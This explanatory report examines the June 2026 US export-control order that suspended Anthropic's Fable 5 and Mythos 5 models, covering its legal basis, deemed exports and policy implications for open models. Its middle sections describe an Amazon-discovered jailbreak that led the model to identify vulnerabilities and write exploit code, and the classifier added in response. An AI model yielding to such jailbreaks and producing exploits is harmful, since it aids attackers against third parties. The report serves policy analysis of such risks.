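For 18 days in June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to have an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order applied directly to an AI developer, whereas export controls on chips fall mainly on sellers and data centres.

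### The earlier control on model weights

The US government had tried to control AI models once before. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the entry also excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53.

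The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. BIS, the export licensing agency, thought the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks at that time, according to *The open weight paradox*.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". It also stopped enforcing the rule, so the government was not enforcing any control on AI models at the start of June 2026.

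### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said that it did not create mandatory licensing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to anyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

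On Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic. In the first call, they gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

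Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours, but its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter did not mention Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June.

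| Dates in 2026 | Licence needed for foreign nationals | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | None | Fable: the public. Mythos: selected partners |
| 12–26 June | Both models | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Fable, and Mythos outside the approved list | Fable: no customers. Mythos: approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | None | Fable: the public. Mythos: selected partners |

### How a letter can create a licence requirement

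BIS usually changes export controls by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that they often precede a public rule.

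Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

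The order could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law may treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose an Indian engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If a model's weights are controlled technology, giving her a copy counts as exporting them to India, even if they never leave the building. The rule does not apply to her Indian colleague with a green card, because he is a lawful permanent resident.

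Anthropic's customers also had to consider deemed exports. Greenberg Traurig warned them that foreign employees and contractors might reach a controlled model indirectly, such as through a coding tool that automatically sends requests to it. An American bank with Canadian programmers might have had to check its software as well as its list of Claude accounts.

### Whether using a model is an export

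It is easier to decide whether an export has occurred when an engineer has a copy of the weights. Most people who use Fable only send it a question and get an answer, and many lawyers doubted that this was an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating access to the model as an export. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had held for years that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

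The government could reply that users can extract the technology from a model's answers. In distillation, a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The regulations do not treat giving the machine-readable version of a program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

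Another possibility is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not specify any kind of answer. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government would then have to justify blocking every foreign user on the grounds that Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

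The order's geographical scope is also hard to defend. A provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia does not obviously justify a ban on a Canadian lawyer. The law firm Mayer Brown considered a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, which asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for interim controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

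Some lawyers were more sympathetic. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the argument that the system was "working as designed". On this argument, export law has always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical questions afterwards. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that using the model is an export.

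No court ruled on whether the government had the authority to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged that authority in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

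A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source familiar with the phone calls said the company had dismissed their concerns. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

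Reporters also found other possible reasons for the controls. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials told Anthropic the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak, and a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but apparently gave no evidence for it.

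Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Another told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

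Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the jailbreak, Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. If the Amazon report was the only evidence officials had, blocking Fable probably did little to stop attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

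Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's, but the company ran the tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. The government has not published technical evidence for its view. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse than the Amazon report, and Anthropic's tests would not address a suspicion that a hostile group was using the model. Accounts of the dispute over the phone calls come largely from anonymous sources.

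### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious use and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- Give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and let it test their safeguards before a broad release.
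- Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards with them.
- Set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic acknowledged that the list combined new proposals with work it already did, but did not say which items were new. It promised a "significant" amount of computing power but gave no figure. The list contained no deadlines or penalties, although the government could presumably send another letter if dissatisfied.

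Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This data could help Anthropic block only foreign users if it received a similar order.

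OpenAI accepted restrictions without being placed under a licence requirement. On 26 June it said that, at the government's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted, but it is unclear how much vetting the government did itself. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a process for future releases.

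Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to cooperate with pre-release review. The executive order had made the review voluntary, but a developer that refused now had to consider whether it would receive a letter like Anthropic's.

### A fast order with no published standard

The shutdown was a clear change in conduct that customers could see. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours of the letter, three days after putting it on sale and at a high cost to itself. Anthropic said it would not have recalled the model for such a narrow jailbreak, so the order almost certainly caused the shutdown.

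The lasting effects are smaller and harder to verify. Customers may notice the new classifier when it blocks a request, but they cannot see how much early access officials get or how quickly Anthropic tells them about a jailbreak.

Other developers could learn little from the order about what the government expected of them. The Commerce Department did not say how serious a jailbreak must be to trigger a licence requirement, or how good a model's safeguards must be to avoid one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic is probably right if officials apply that standard literally, since no known safeguard stops every jailbreak.

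Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and add them to a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know the limit. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find the technique. The scale could help officials decide when to act, but the companies have an interest in setting a high threshold.

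The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out political motives. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, though it was not a legal order like the one Anthropic received.

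Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). A statute could set out when the government may shut down a model and how a developer can appeal.

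The order does not appear to have been based on any international norm. Lutnick cited American provisions, and his government made the decision alone. Many states license exports of civilian technology with military uses, but they do not appear to have agreed that using an AI model over the internet counts as receiving an export. In Seoul, Anthropic had promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. Under that promise, Anthropic itself judged whether a model was safe enough to release, and it considered Fable safe enough.

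The order also applied to citizens of America's allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. The G7 countries were meeting within days of the order, as Bracy noted in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If they had agreed on common conditions for restricting a model and each had applied them, the shutdown would be a much better example of an international norm becoming an obligation for a developer.

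### Why export controls work poorly on open models

The government could remove Fable from use worldwide because Anthropic controlled access to it. If Anthropic had published the weights, people anywhere could have downloaded copies and run them on their own computers, and a letter to the company could not have stopped them. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for such models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

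Export law is also weaker once a model's weights are published, because American regulations generally do not cover technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. The January 2025 rule exempted published weights for this reason. Harvard Law Review suggests that even Fable might have qualified for a related exception for widely distributed software. That seems doubtful, because Fable's users could send it requests but never received the software.

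The government could instead require a licence before a developer publishes a model's weights. But weights posted on a public website are available in every country at once, so officials would in effect be deciding whether the developer could publish them at all. The developer could check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, but an article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. Identity checks also would not prevent an approved user from passing a copy on. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable would offer little protection in a downloaded model, because the user could leave it out.

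A licence rule for American developers would also leave foreign models available. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already publish model weights, and the Commerce Department cannot order them to withdraw a model as it ordered Anthropic to do. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, since most universities, startups and governments cannot afford to build their own. This is a strong objection to a general ban, but a weaker reason to let a company publish a model with hacking abilities that no other open model has.

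After an open model is published, the government's best remaining way to restrict its use is probably to control advanced chips. A company needs many of these chips to serve the model to millions of people, but a small group of attackers needs far fewer.
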